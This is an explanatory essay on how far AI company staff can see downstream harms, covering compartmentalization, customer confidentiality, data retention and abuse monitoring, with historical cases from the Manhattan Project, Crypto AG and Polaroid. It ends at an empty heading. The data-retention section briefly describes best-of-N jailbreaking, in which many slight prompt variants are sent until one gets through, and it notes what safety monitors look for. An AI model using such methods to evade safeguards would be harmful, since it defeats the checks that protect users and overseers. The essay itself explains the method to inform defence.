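# What staff of AI companies can know about downstream harms, and when they can act on it

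## Who in an AI company can see how its systems are used

Most of the good and harm that artificial intelligence (AI) does comes after the companies that develop it have supplied it to other businesses, governments and the public. A *downstream harm* is a harm that arises from how a customer or end user uses a system after its makers have supplied it. For example, a shop guard might throw out the wrong person because of a false face match, or a criminal might have a chatbot draft ransom demands. The engineers, researchers and sales staff behind the system often see none of this, and some of them would object if they did. Long before AI companies existed, weapons scientists and camera makers faced the same questions about what they could find out and what they could then do without breaking a contract or a law.

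A person can easily know one of four things about a system without knowing the others: what it can do, who has it, what they use it for, and what results. A researcher who has measured a model's skill at finding software flaws may not know which banks or spy agencies have bought it. An account manager may know the buyer's name but little about the purpose. Even someone who knows the purpose may never learn the results, because the people affected may not know either. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019), an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes a charge that the American Civil Liberties Union filed against Facebook in 2018 over a tool that allegedly let employers aim job advertisements only at men. Plaintiffs were hard to find because, as their lawyer explained, "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing."

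### From the training run to the end user

The American company Anthropic documents who handles the data at each stage for its Claude models, which makes them a convenient example.

The researchers who train and test a model know best what it can do. A few of them also see real conversations. When consumers let Anthropic train on their chats, the company first removes the link between the chats and the user's identity and lets only a small number of training staff read them, according to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*.

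Next, the company's own employees use the model, sometimes long before anyone outside does. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety organization Apollo Research, calls this internal deployment and acknowledges a large gap in public information about it. Product teams then build the model into applications and into an application programming interface (API), through which a customer's software sends prompts and receives outputs. These teams can track request volumes, error rates and revenue, but those measures don't show what the customer's own users see on their screens, which the customer designs.

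Many customers buy through a cloud company instead, and that company may then hold their data. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud provider processes the data and any retained conversations stay in its environment, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. On Claude Platform on AWS, a different product, Anthropic handles the retained data itself, so a firm that uses Claude through Amazon may have its records with either Amazon or Anthropic.

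A government contractor might combine the model with maps, a case database and a search screen, and sell the package to a ministry. The AI company's customer is then the contractor rather than the ministry. Anthropic's API lets a customer send profiles of its own end customers, but these contain descriptive data, not prompts or outputs, and Anthropic receives them only if the contractor sends them.

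The official at the far end of the chain knows what the system is for. Christopher Wylie, the whistleblower in the Cambridge Analytica affair, came from this end of a similar chain. He had worked not for Facebook but for the firm that harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles for political advertising. Katyal counts him among the few technology whistleblowers who risked liability for breaking a nondisclosure agreement.

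### Compartmentalization

*Compartmentalization* means dividing work and information so that each person learns only what their task requires. It follows the rule of *need to know*, under which people are entitled to information only if they have a task that depends on it, whatever their rank or security clearance.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses a system it calls "tenting". Only people cleared for a project may see its code and data, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported, and the restrictions also cover conversations between teams. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model in 2024, only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the *Financial Times*. OpenAI has since refined the approach. These accounts come from the press and rely partly on unnamed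 sources, so the present rules may differ.

AI companies usually restrict what their staff can see in order to protect trade secrets. RAND, an American research institute, distinguishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from the "algorithmic insights" that went into it. A company can keep weights in one place under guard, and Anthropic has done this with measures such as two-person authorization and limits on outgoing bandwidth. Insights are spread among people, so to protect them a company has to limit what colleagues tell one another. United States law gives companies another reason to restrict access, because a trade secret keeps its protection only if the owner takes reasonable measures to guard it. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, a guide from the law firm Fenwick, advises AI companies to enforce "least-privilege" access, meaning the minimum that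 each job needs.

Companies sometimes restrict internal access to information for public safety. In December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. Few people would want those details to circulate freely, even inside the two companies. Outside evaluators are similarly careful. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, gives each unreleased model a codename, which its staff use even when both people in a conversation know which model it means.

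These limits on access reduce the kind of knowledge that insiders otherwise have most of. An employee without access may not know what the company's strongest model can do, let alone who will get it. Stix and colleagues nevertheless recommend restricting access to powerful internal models further, with tiers based on necessity and possibly on security clearance. They pair this with an oversight board and a duty to give selected staff and government agencies the results of safety tests. Without the board and that duty, tighter access would reduce not only the number of people who could steal a model but also the number who could raise objections.

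### Customer confidentiality

A law firm's prompts may contain privileged advice, and a drug company's may contain reports of side effects. *Customer confidentiality* covers the contractual, legal and technical limits on a supplier's staff seeing such material. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that regulated businesses told the company that strict rules govern who may read this material, and that only their own staff should review suspicious conversations. Large American banks wanted to settle questions including "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look," according to an industry representative quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

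The strictest common setting is *zero data retention*, under which the supplier stores neither the prompt nor the answer after responding. This makes it harder to detect some attacks that only show up across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", for instance, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one gets through. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this difficulty as a reason for a rule that took effect on June 9, 2026, which generally requires business customers to accept 30 days of storage if they want the company's strongest models.

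Many customers resisted, and both leading companies looked for ways to resolve the conflict. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to detect patterns across requests without OpenAI keeping any prompts or answers. In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which leaves stored conversations in the customer's own cloud account. On November 23, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that enterprise customers could now store conversations this way.

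| Arrangement | Who stores prompts and outputs | Whose staff may read them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, zero retention (most older models) | Nobody, apart from flagged material (up to two years) and what the law requires | Anthropic's, in a safety or incident investigation |
| Anthropic, strongest models, standard terms | Anthropic or the cloud provider, for 30 days | On Anthropic's systems, a small set of approved reviewers, for example after an automated flag |
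| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | The customer's own |
| OpenAI, zero retention | Nobody, apart from suspected child abuse images | OpenAI's, for those images |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's new systems send their warnings to different places. OpenAI's gives the company a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). At the time of the preview, nobody outside could check how it worked, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Anthropic's system sends the alert to the customer, whose staff handle it, and no Anthropic employee has to review it. That is sensible when someone has stolen a customer's password, but much less useful when the harm comes from the customer's own policy, because the alert then goes to the organization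 that chose the policy. Most such cases would not trigger an alert anyway, because the monitors look for things like cyberattacks, biological weapons work and leaked credentials.

A customer can also run software on its own machines. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model without contacting the developer. Even when the developer hosts the model, part of the work may happen on other machines. When Claude operates a customer's computer, the screenshots and files stay in the customer's environment, and Anthropic does not store them.

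### Classification

Governments classify information whose release could endanger operations, intelligence sources or lives. Only people who have a clearance and need the information for their work may see it, and they may share it only with others who meet both conditions. An engineer with a clearance may therefore know what a military customer does with a model but be forbidden to tell her own manager, or the colleagues who enforce the company's *usage policy*, its rules on what customers may do. A commercial customer can waive confidentiality, but a cleared employee cannot waive the secrecy of classified information, and disclosing it can be a crime. Some military deployments also run on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the public internet, so the supplier cannot access the system remotely.

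### What monitoring still reveals, and to whom

When an AI company hosts a model itself, prompts pass through its computers, where automated classifiers can examine them. Anthropic keeps the classifiers' results even under zero retention. If they flag a chat as a violation of its usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API. It says that its Modified Abuse Monitoring setting excludes a customer's content from those logs, apart from image and file inputs in rare cases.

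Very few people read the conversations that classifiers flag. For consumer chats, Anthropic limits policy reviews to designated members of its trust and safety team who need to know. For business data under the 30-day rule, no employee can read conversations by default, and a log that reviewers cannot alter records every access. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a feed that tells eligible customers, within two business days, that someone has viewed their content. The feed names the reviewer's department but not the reviewer. Its only two reason codes are a usage-policy or safety investigation and an incident that affects the customer. Neither covers an engineer who is merely uneasy about a client, so she would have to persuade the safety team to open an investigation.

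Other staff get summaries. Anthropic's Clio system groups conversations by topic, strips out private details and gives employees no access to the raw text. Anthropic also sets minimum group sizes so that the results do not expose individuals or small groups of customers. Clio might show that many people use Claude to sort job applications, but it is designed not to show that one particular ministry uses Claude to sort asylum claims.

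Investigators at both companies also publish threat reports about accounts they have caught. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool in a campaign to extort at least 17 organizations. In the second half of 2025, users appealed about 52,000 account bans, of which Anthropic overturned about 1,700. The company also reported 5,005 pieces of content to the American clearinghouse for child exploitation in that period. Suppliers therefore see a good deal of misuse, but mostly by people who break the rules. Their classifiers have little to detect when a paying institution does something harmful within the rules.

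### The problem of many hands

If a harm follows, it can be hard to hold anyone accountable. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, he argued, that it is difficult, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the outcome. The philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Her cases included the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal, in the 1980s. Programmers, engineers, managers and hospital staff had all contributed, and no single fault explained the deaths.

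Thompson argued that individuals are still responsible for what they help to cause unless they acted under compulsion or in ignorance, and that ignorance excuses only those who were not negligent about it. The three barriers create a great deal of honest ignorance among AI staff, mostly for good reasons. But someone who could easily have asked and preferred not to has a weaker excuse than someone whom the law prevented from knowing.

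An employee with a concern has roughly six ways to act, and they demand different amounts of knowledge.

- Ask who the customer is and what the contract allows. This takes no evidence, and a refusal to answer is worth noting.
- Refuse the task, or request a transfer. A doubt about one's own work is enough, although a colleague can often take over.
- Report inside the company, to a manager, the safety team, the lawyers or the board. Some of these people can open records that the employee cannot.
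- Report to an authority such as a regulator or an inspector general. Whistleblower laws protect some of these reports, depending on their content, who makes them and who receives them.
- Go public, usually through a journalist. Outsiders may hold the missing pieces, but confidentiality agreements and secrecy laws weigh most heavily here.
- Resign. Anyone can do this on suspicion alone, at the price of losing access to whatever might have confirmed it.

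### One engineer, three customers

Suppose an engineer halves the error rate of her company's image-recognition model on blurred and badly lit pictures. Her test results show what the model can do, and they would be the same no matter who bought it.

The first buyer is a retailer that connects through the API. An engineer at the AI company can probably learn the retailer's name from the sales team. The retailer may be using the system to count stock or to match shoppers' faces against a list of suspected thieves. She cannot read its requests to check, but she can ask the policy team whether anyone has approved face matching. Harm from face matching has a fair chance of coming to light, because shoppers know when a guard has stopped them and can complain. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years,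 alleging that false matches had led its staff to follow and accuse innocent customers. The complaint was public, so an engineer at a supplier could have read it.

Suppose a foreign ministry uses an AI company's model inside a contractor's product, which runs on a reseller's cloud. The company's sales record may name only the contractor. Consulates might be using the product to read damaged passports, or police might be using it to pick faces out of protest footage, and neither use looks like the attacks that automated monitors search for. The reseller or the ministry holds any stored images. People harmed by an error may not know that software was involved. Staff can learn more outside the company, from public tenders, local journalism and human rights groups. Technical requests can also provide clues. If the contractor keeps asking for higher accuracy on crowds filmed from above at dusk,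 the product is probably not being used to read passports.

If the customer is a classified military program, an employee without a clearance may not learn that it exists. A colleague with a clearance can't confirm her guess or reassure her, and may honestly answer "I can't tell you." If the program's network is sealed off, the company receives no logs to review. She can still infer something from her own work, such as what her managers want her to improve, on what kind of images, and how urgently.

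## Secret purposes at the Manhattan Project and Crypto AG

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. Hundreds of thousands of Americans worked on it, but few knew what weapon they were helping to build. Leslie Groves, the army general who led the project, made compartmentalization the core of its security. He wrote in his memoirs that he let people learn what their own jobs required "and nothing else." He thought this also made them work better, because it kept them from spending working hours satisfying their curiosity.

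Workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Scientists disliked the limits on discussion and won one large exception at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly meetings where researchers could discuss one another's problems, because he thought they could not solve the hard ones otherwise. People still talked despite the controls, and the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) cites the project's official history for its count of more than 1,500 leak investigations.

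The historian Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found a peak of 125,310 active employees in a once-secret personnel report. Turnover was so high that he estimates about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945, roughly one American in 250. This estimate counts anyone hired twice as two people.

*Life* magazine guessed in 1945 that no more than a few dozen men had known the project's full meaning and that perhaps a thousand others had known it involved atoms. Those figures look low. Los Alamos alone employed up to a couple of thousand people, and 70 people at one Chicago laboratory signed a petition about atomic bombs three weeks before Hiroshima. But even if 5,000 people knew, they would have been only about 1 percent of those who worked on the project.

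### What the operators at Oak Ridge were told

At the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, about 10,000 young women operated calutrons, machines that used magnets to separate the uranium needed for a bomb from the more common kind. Many came straight from high school. The Y-12 National Security Complex's *Both construction and operations continue to increase* records the account of one operator, Gladys Owens. She still remembered 60 years later that a man in authority had told her training class he could teach them how to do the job but not what it was, and that "if our enemy gets it first, God help us!" Supervisors told operators that they were making some sort of catalyst, according to Ted Rockwell, an engineer quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Y-12 Plant*.

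The plant's engineers also made it harder for operators to tell from their instruments how pure the uranium was. As it became purer, the engineers fitted the meters with shunts, electrical bypasses that kept the normal reading the same, so an operator could watch her dial for a year and see no sign of progress. George Banic, who worked on the machines, said the women "didn't know what the actual purity of the feed material was."

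Groves had a point about efficiency, at least for this kind of work. Kenneth Nichols, the army officer who oversaw the plant, recalled a weeklong production race in which the operators beat the physicists who had developed the machines. The physicists kept stopping to investigate small fluctuations. The National Park Service's *The Calutron Girls* explains that the operators instead called a supervisor when something went wrong. Oppenheimer got his meetings because designing the bomb was a different kind of work.

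Several women remembered coworkers who vanished from their jobs, often after asking too many questions, and disclosing the project's secrets could lead to ten years in prison. Some operators still learned or guessed a little about the work. Wynona Butner, who had studied some chemistry, guessed that the product was near the bottom of the periodic table. Willie Baker heard someone let slip that they were building a bomb, but this meant little to her because she didn't know what an atomic bomb was.

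The women learned what their work had been for on August 6, 1945, after the bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. Ruth Huddleston was glad at first because her boyfriend would be coming home, but then she heard about the dead. "I didn't much like that idea that I had a part in it," she told an interviewer, though she also thought somebody had to do it. By then it was too late for her to refuse the work or ask for a transfer.

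### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, knew he was building an atomic bomb. He had joined because he feared Germany would get one first. Rotblat wrote about 40 years later that his doubts began at a dinner in March 1944, when General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, remarked that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Rotblat was sure of Groves's meaning, though not of his exact words.

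He heard this because he was lodging with James Chadwick, the head of the British team, and Groves often came to dinner. A physicist in the single men's quarters would probably not have heard it. So even a scientist who understood the weapon completely might know little about the plans for it.

Late in 1944 it became clear that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, and Rotblat asked to leave. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos showed him a thick file of allegations that he was a spy who planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had broken a security regulation by meeting an acquaintance in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission, but he could show that agents had invented the rest. The chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed he would say he was worried about his wife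 in Poland. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once Germany was out of the race for the bomb. Rotblat tried to understand why others who had joined for the same reason as he had stayed. The explanation he heard most often was scientific curiosity, because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work before they debated its use. Others expected it to save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought all of these people were a minority, and that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were "quite content" to let other people decide what to do with it.

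That is only Rotblat's impression of his colleagues, and he could not ask them at the time. The order to keep quiet also prevented most of what his resignation could have achieved, because nobody at Los Alamos heard his argument. He had far more influence after the war, when he helped found the Pugwash Conferences, which brought scientists together to work against nuclear weapons. He shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the organization in 1995.

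### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

The scientists at Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory had finished much of their work by 1945 and had time to think about what would follow. In June a committee under the physicist James Franck called for a demonstration of the bomb to warn Japan before any attack. A government advisory panel of four physicists, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, rejected the proposal. "We see no acceptable alternative to direct military use," they wrote, as quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

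Leo Szilard, the laboratory's chief physicist, had helped write the Franck Report. He had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and drafted the letter that Albert Einstein signed in 1939 to urge the United States to start work on a bomb. In the spring of 1945 he took a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who refused to pass it to President Truman. Szilard then wrote a petition. According to Mitchell's *The First Nuclear Protest*, he called atomic bombs "a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" in the first version, dated July 3, and asked Truman not to use them in the current phase of the war. In a cover letter to colleagues the next day, he reminded them that many people condemned Germans for staying silent about Nazi crimes.

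Szilard softened the text to win more signatures. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), is dated July 17, the day after the first test explosion. Its 70 signers accepted that the United States might have to use the bomb, but only after it had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. They ranged from Szilard and Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, to research assistants, a technician and Mildred Ginsberg, who did calculations under the job title "computer."

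An earlier draft of the petition spread quickly at Oak Ridge until the military stopped it, reasoning that a petition against using the bomb implied that a usable bomb existed. Edward Teller meant to circulate the petition at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Teller later said he was ashamed of giving in. Groves's rule also limited the number of possible signers at every site, because people who did not know about the bomb could not object to it.

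Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves held it until August, then sent it to the office of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. An assistant there filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman ever saw it.

The signers' knowledge therefore gave them very little influence over the decision. Prompt delivery of the petition might not have changed that. Lilli Hornig, a chemist at Los Alamos, liked the idea of a petition but believed that the military had made up its mind long before. Scientists also disagreed with one another, and the four on the advisory panel, who knew at least as much as Szilard, used their access to argue for the attack. But the route still mattered, because an official channel is not much use to dissenters when everything has to pass through the person most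 opposed to them. Groves could stop the petition just by delaying it.

After the war, Groves looked for evidence that Szilard had broken secrecy laws and found none. Less famous signers of Szilard's petition had less protection. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, few of the signers continued to work on weapons, because some could not get a security clearance and others still objected. The archive file with the petition also holds two later lists that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and give the dates when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who published these papers online, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. The lists are consistent with this but do not prove it.

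### Crypto AG's secret owners

Everyone at Oak Ridge knew there was a secret, but most employees at Crypto AG, a company in the Swiss town of Zug, thought they were making machines that kept governments' messages safe. On June 12, 1970, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, became the company's joint owners so that they could sell other countries machines whose messages they could read. The CIA bought out the Germans in 1994, according to the Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*.

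The company's founder, Boris Hagelin, had already cooperated with American codebreakers under an unwritten agreement in the 1950s. A Liechtenstein law firm helped hide who owned the shares, and the new owners kept the sale secret from nearly everyone at the company. Its customers eventually included more than 60 countries, among them Iran, India, Egypt and Argentina, according to the University of Warwick's *Operation Rubicon*.

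The full story came out in February 2020, when the German broadcaster ZDF, the *Washington Post* and Swiss television published a joint investigation, which DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) summarizes. They had unusually good evidence. Greg Miller of the *Post* had obtained a secret CIA history of the operation, and ZDF had a similar account from the BND, as NPR explained in its interview with Miller. The agencies may have exaggerated their successes in these histories, but they had little reason to invent an operation they spent decades denying.

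An electronic cipher machine disguises a message by combining it with a long stream of characters that should look random to anyone without the key. A designer can weaken the machine by making the stream repeat sooner than it seems to, or by making the rest of the stream predictable from a short stretch. The message still looks like gibberish and a second machine with the right key still decodes it, so customers don't notice the weakness. Neither does an engineer who checks only that the machine meets its specification.

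Miller's article, *The Intelligence Coup of the Century* (2020), describes how those specifications reached the engineers. In 1979 the agencies recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematician, to work at Crypto AG. He met regularly with codebreakers from the American National Security Agency (NSA) and its German counterpart, worked out new designs with them and gave the blueprints to the company's engineers. The company also got advice from visitors such as Nora Mackebee, an NSA specialist who came to the factory as a consultant from Intercom Associates, a CIA front. It is normal for a mathematician to design a cipher and for engineers to build the circuits, so the arrangement itself gave nobody much reason to be suspicious.

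### The engineers who noticed

Peter Frutiger, the head of research and development, noticed that NSA and German officials intervened whenever he tried to use his own algorithms. He improved some of the algorithms anyway, and the company fired him on March 10, 1977. Malicious Life, a podcast on the history of computer security, connects his dismissal to the help he gave the Syrian military in fixing its voice encryption equipment. Frutiger then told the Swiss justice ministry that someone was tampering with the machines. The head of the federal police quietly had some of them examined, and the examiners found that the algorithms were not what they should have been. The police decided that they did not have enough evidence to go to court, according to the Crypto Museum's *Hans Bühler*.

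A year after Frutiger left, the company hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer who had worked in radio astronomy in the United States. Miller reports that the NSA considered her "too bright to remain unwitting." She and a colleague, Jürg Spörndli, tested one of the company's machines and concluded that they could break its code by comparing about 100 characters of scrambled text with the original message. Caflisch later designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared it could not read the messages. The company had put the algorithm into 50 machines before executives noticed. They sold those machines to banks and returned to the weak version for the rest.

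Caflisch kept her job, but she told Miller that "not all questions appeared to be welcome." The chief executive, Heinz Wagner, knew about the owners. He once told some of the researchers that the company was not entirely free to do what it wanted. They took this to mean that the German government was imposing limits, and the explanation seems to have satisfied them.

The guess was reasonable. Caflisch and Spörndli had the technical skill to show that a machine was weak, but they could not learn from examining it whether the cause was incompetence, an export rule or a spy agency that owned the company. The proof was in share records and secret meetings, which engineers ordinarily had no reason to know about.

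Spörndli, who spent 16 years at the company, felt that he had cheated its customers. Opinions about the operation differ. It gave Western governments valuable intelligence about wars and terrorist attacks, but it also relied on deceiving customers in thousands of transactions that employees carried out in good faith. The employees had no chance to decide which mattered more to them.

### Hans Bühler, the salesman

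Hans Bühler, one of Crypto AG's best salesmen, suffered most from not knowing. He often traveled to Iran, and in March 1992 the Iranian authorities arrested him there on accusations that included spying and bribery. They interrogated him three times a day for nine months. He could not have revealed the company's secret, because nobody had told him. The CIA later concluded that Iran had probably seized him more or less at random, to gain leverage after the Swiss arrested an Iranian murder suspect. Even so, his employers had sent him to sell rigged machines to Iran after its government had already questioned him about them.

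Iran set bail at one million dollars. The BND secretly paid all of it after the White House refused to let the CIA pay half, and Bühler reached Zurich in January 1993. He began telling journalists that the machines had back doors, and the company fired him in March. The CIA and BND thought firing him was a mistake and would have preferred to keep him close. A week later he found and dialed a phone number that a journalist had slipped into his pocket at the airport, and Frutiger answered.

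Bühler now had some of the technical evidence he had lacked, and he too went to the federal police, who interviewed former engineers in 1994. One engineer with 27 years at the company said he had proof that the CIA and BND had manipulated a particular machine, but that his non-disclosure agreement prevented him from sharing the proof. Another described the weakening of a voice encryptor as "cryptographic castration." Frutiger, who said his life was in danger, changed his story under pressure and lost the investigators' trust. The police found no grounds to continue and closed the case that December.

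When the police closed the case, part of the Swiss government had known for more than a year that Bühler was broadly right. According to the Crypto Museum, an official in Swiss military intelligence told the CIA that he could ensure the investigation would find no manipulation. In November 2020 the parliamentary delegation that supervises the Swiss intelligence services published an inquiry, which found that Swiss foreign intelligence had had reliable information since autumn 1993 that foreign intelligence services owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak machines. Swiss foreign intelligence largely kept this from the ministers responsible for it.

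In July 1994 the company obtained a court order barring Bühler from repeating his accusations, and the CIA planned to drag out the lawsuit until he ran out of money or energy. He broke the order by speaking to the *Baltimore Sun* in 1995 and had to settle. He agreed to declare his accusations groundless and to pay 100,000 Swiss francs each time he talked to the press. The *Sun* published its investigation anyway. Bühler died in July 2018, less than two years before the CIA's own history confirmed the main part of his story.

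### Choosing not to know

Some people at these organizations could have learned more but preferred not to. In a recollection held by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, a woman who posed at the calutron controls at Oak Ridge for publicity photographs told an interviewer that she "had no idea what we were doing and was afraid to find out." She reasoned that she couldn't let slip what she didn't know, which was prudent given the possible prison sentence. The scientists whom Rotblat described as content to leave the decisions to others had less excuse, because they already understood the weapon.

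Psychologists and economists have studied a simpler version of this choice in the laboratory. In the standard game, a player chooses to receive either $6 or $5, and the choice also determines what a stranger gets. In one version, the stranger gets $1 if the player takes $6 and $5 if the player takes $5. In the other, the stranger's payments are reversed, so taking $6 is better for both. Some players see which version they are in. Others can click a button to find out for free, or decide without looking.

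*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023) is a meta-analysis of such experiments, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. About 40 percent of those who could ask for the information chose not to. People who had to ask for it made altruistic choices 15.6 percentage points less often than people who received it automatically.

One explanation is that ignorance lets people take the $6 and tell themselves that it probably did no harm. Some people who don't look may be selfish and would have taken the money anyway, and others may not be paying attention. But these people cannot account for the whole difference, because the groups who received the information automatically must have included similar people. Vu and colleagues also found that players who chose to look were about 7 points more generous than players who received the information without asking, which suggests that people who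 already care about others are more likely to look.

The share of engineers who avoid finding out what their customers do may differ from the 40 percent seen in the experiment. The players faced strangers, small sums and a single decision, and they could act at once on what they learned. An engineer who asks about a customer may annoy her manager, get half an answer and still have no way to change the outcome. She also has a salary and friendships to protect, which could make her more reluctant to look than someone with a dollar at stake. But engineers tend to be curious about how things work. Caflisch, for example, decided on her own to test whether she could break her employer's machines.

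The comparison between the two groups is more useful because it concerns how people receive information rather than how many of them are curious. Where a company can lawfully tell its staff who the customer is and what the system is for, it could put both facts on the first page of the project brief, because some people will never ask for a file that is only available on request. Companies often cannot lawfully share these facts when the work is classified and military.

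## Polaroid and South Africa's identity passes

Polaroid, which made instant cameras and film in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had sold its products in South Africa since 1938. The business was not secret, but the company had never mentioned it to Caroline Hunter, a chemist in its color laboratory, or to Ken Williams, one of its photographers. They found out by chance in September 1970.

On their way to lunch, they saw a mock-up of an identity card pinned to a bulletin board. It had a colleague's photograph and the words "Department of the Mines, Republic of South Africa," according to Ainissa Ramirez in *How Two African-American Employees Exposed Polaroid's Role In Apartheid South Africa*. Jovonna Jones, a scholar of Black photography, writes that Hunter still does not know what the card was for or how it got there.

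The words meant something to Hunter because a high school teacher had taught her about apartheid, the system of racial separation that kept South Africa's white minority in power. For two weeks she and Williams went to the library after work to read about the country, and its identity documents worried them most.

### The passbook and the ID-2

South African law required Black people over 16 to carry a passbook with their photograph, fingerprints, address and employer's name. Without the employer's signature, they could stay no more than 72 hours in "white" areas, which made up most of the country. Drew Thompson, in *The Labour of Solidarity*, cites a 1971 newspaper report that about 44,000 people, half of all prisoners, were in jail for breaking the pass laws. Hunter recalled in WGBH's *How a Cambridge Woman's Campaign Against Polaroid Weakened Apartheid* (2013) that Black South Africans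 called the passbooks their "handcuffs."

Polaroid's ID-2, launched in 1966, looked ideal for making South Africa's identity passes. It used one camera for a person's face and another for their written details. The operator joined the two pictures and sealed them in plastic, which made the card hard to forge. Polaroid advertised up to 200 cards an hour, and American colleges, banks and driver's license offices bought the system. *Polaroid in Südafrika* (Jelonnek, 2019) explains that South African officials had struggled for years with passbooks that took enormous labor to produce and had covers that peeled apart.

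Hunter and Williams concluded that the government was using the ID-2 for passbooks, but nobody has proved this. Jelonnek looked for a passbook that matched the machine's format and found none. Of the roughly 65 machines sent to South Africa, 52 went to private companies and 13 to the military, according to a 1971 letter from ten Polaroid employees to the magazine *Physics Today*.

Polaroid's ordinary film was the clearer link to the pass system. The same letter reported that about 10 percent of passbook photographs were on Polaroid film, which photographers had used in amateur cameras and in identification cameras from other manufacturers. Hunter and Williams's group put Polaroid's share at 20 percent and said the company had admitted it. The two employees were right that Polaroid products served the system, but probably wrong about which product mattered most. They could read about the pass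 laws in any good library but had no access to the company's sales records.

### The demands and the first denials

Williams took their findings to an executive he knew on October 1. Managers first told him they did not know whether Polaroid did business in South Africa, then said that any business there was small. They asked him to find out more and arranged another meeting for the next day, but he did not go because he thought the matter too urgent for more discussion. A second meeting might have taught him more about the film or just used up time. Other managers knew about the business and had been discussing it for six years, according to *Actions at Polaroid* (Contreas, 1971).

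Within days, Hunter and Williams were handing out flyers as the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement (1970). The group demanded that Polaroid leave South Africa completely, condemn apartheid publicly both there and in the United States, and give its South African profits to African liberation movements. More than 200 people, most of them workers, came to its first rally. On October 27 the group called for a worldwide boycott of Polaroid products.

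The company had tried to preempt the criticism. On October 6, G. R. Dicker, its assistant secretary, wrote to all employees that Polaroid had always refused to sell the ID-2 to the government for the apartheid program. He said the company had traced every machine it sold to its distributor, Frank & Hirsch, and found that the buyers used them for staff badges and military identification. Later in the message, he acknowledged that some passbook photographs were on Polaroid film, but said that Polaroid did not supply it and that anyone could buy such film anywhere in the world.

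Chris Nteta, a South African student at Harvard Divinity School, replied at the rally. He compared Polaroid to a landlord who lives in the suburbs and collects rent from slum apartments through someone else. According to *Workers Protest Polaroid's Policy* (Unger, 1970), he also said that the company could not disclaim responsibility for its distributor and was relying on its workers' ignorance of South Africa.

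Two weeks later, the campaign had made Polaroid change its position and treat film as its own concern. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Polaroid Stops Selling Its Film Products To South Africa* (1970), Arthur Barnes, a senior vice-president, announced that the company would stop selling any product, "including film, directly or indirectly," that the government might use for the passes. He added that two representatives were on their way to end sales of the ID-2 to South African industry and the military. It is less clear how much sales changed in practice. In January 1971 the *Financial Mail*, a South African business magazine, reported that Polaroid's identity card systems would be available as before.

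### What happened to Hunter and Williams

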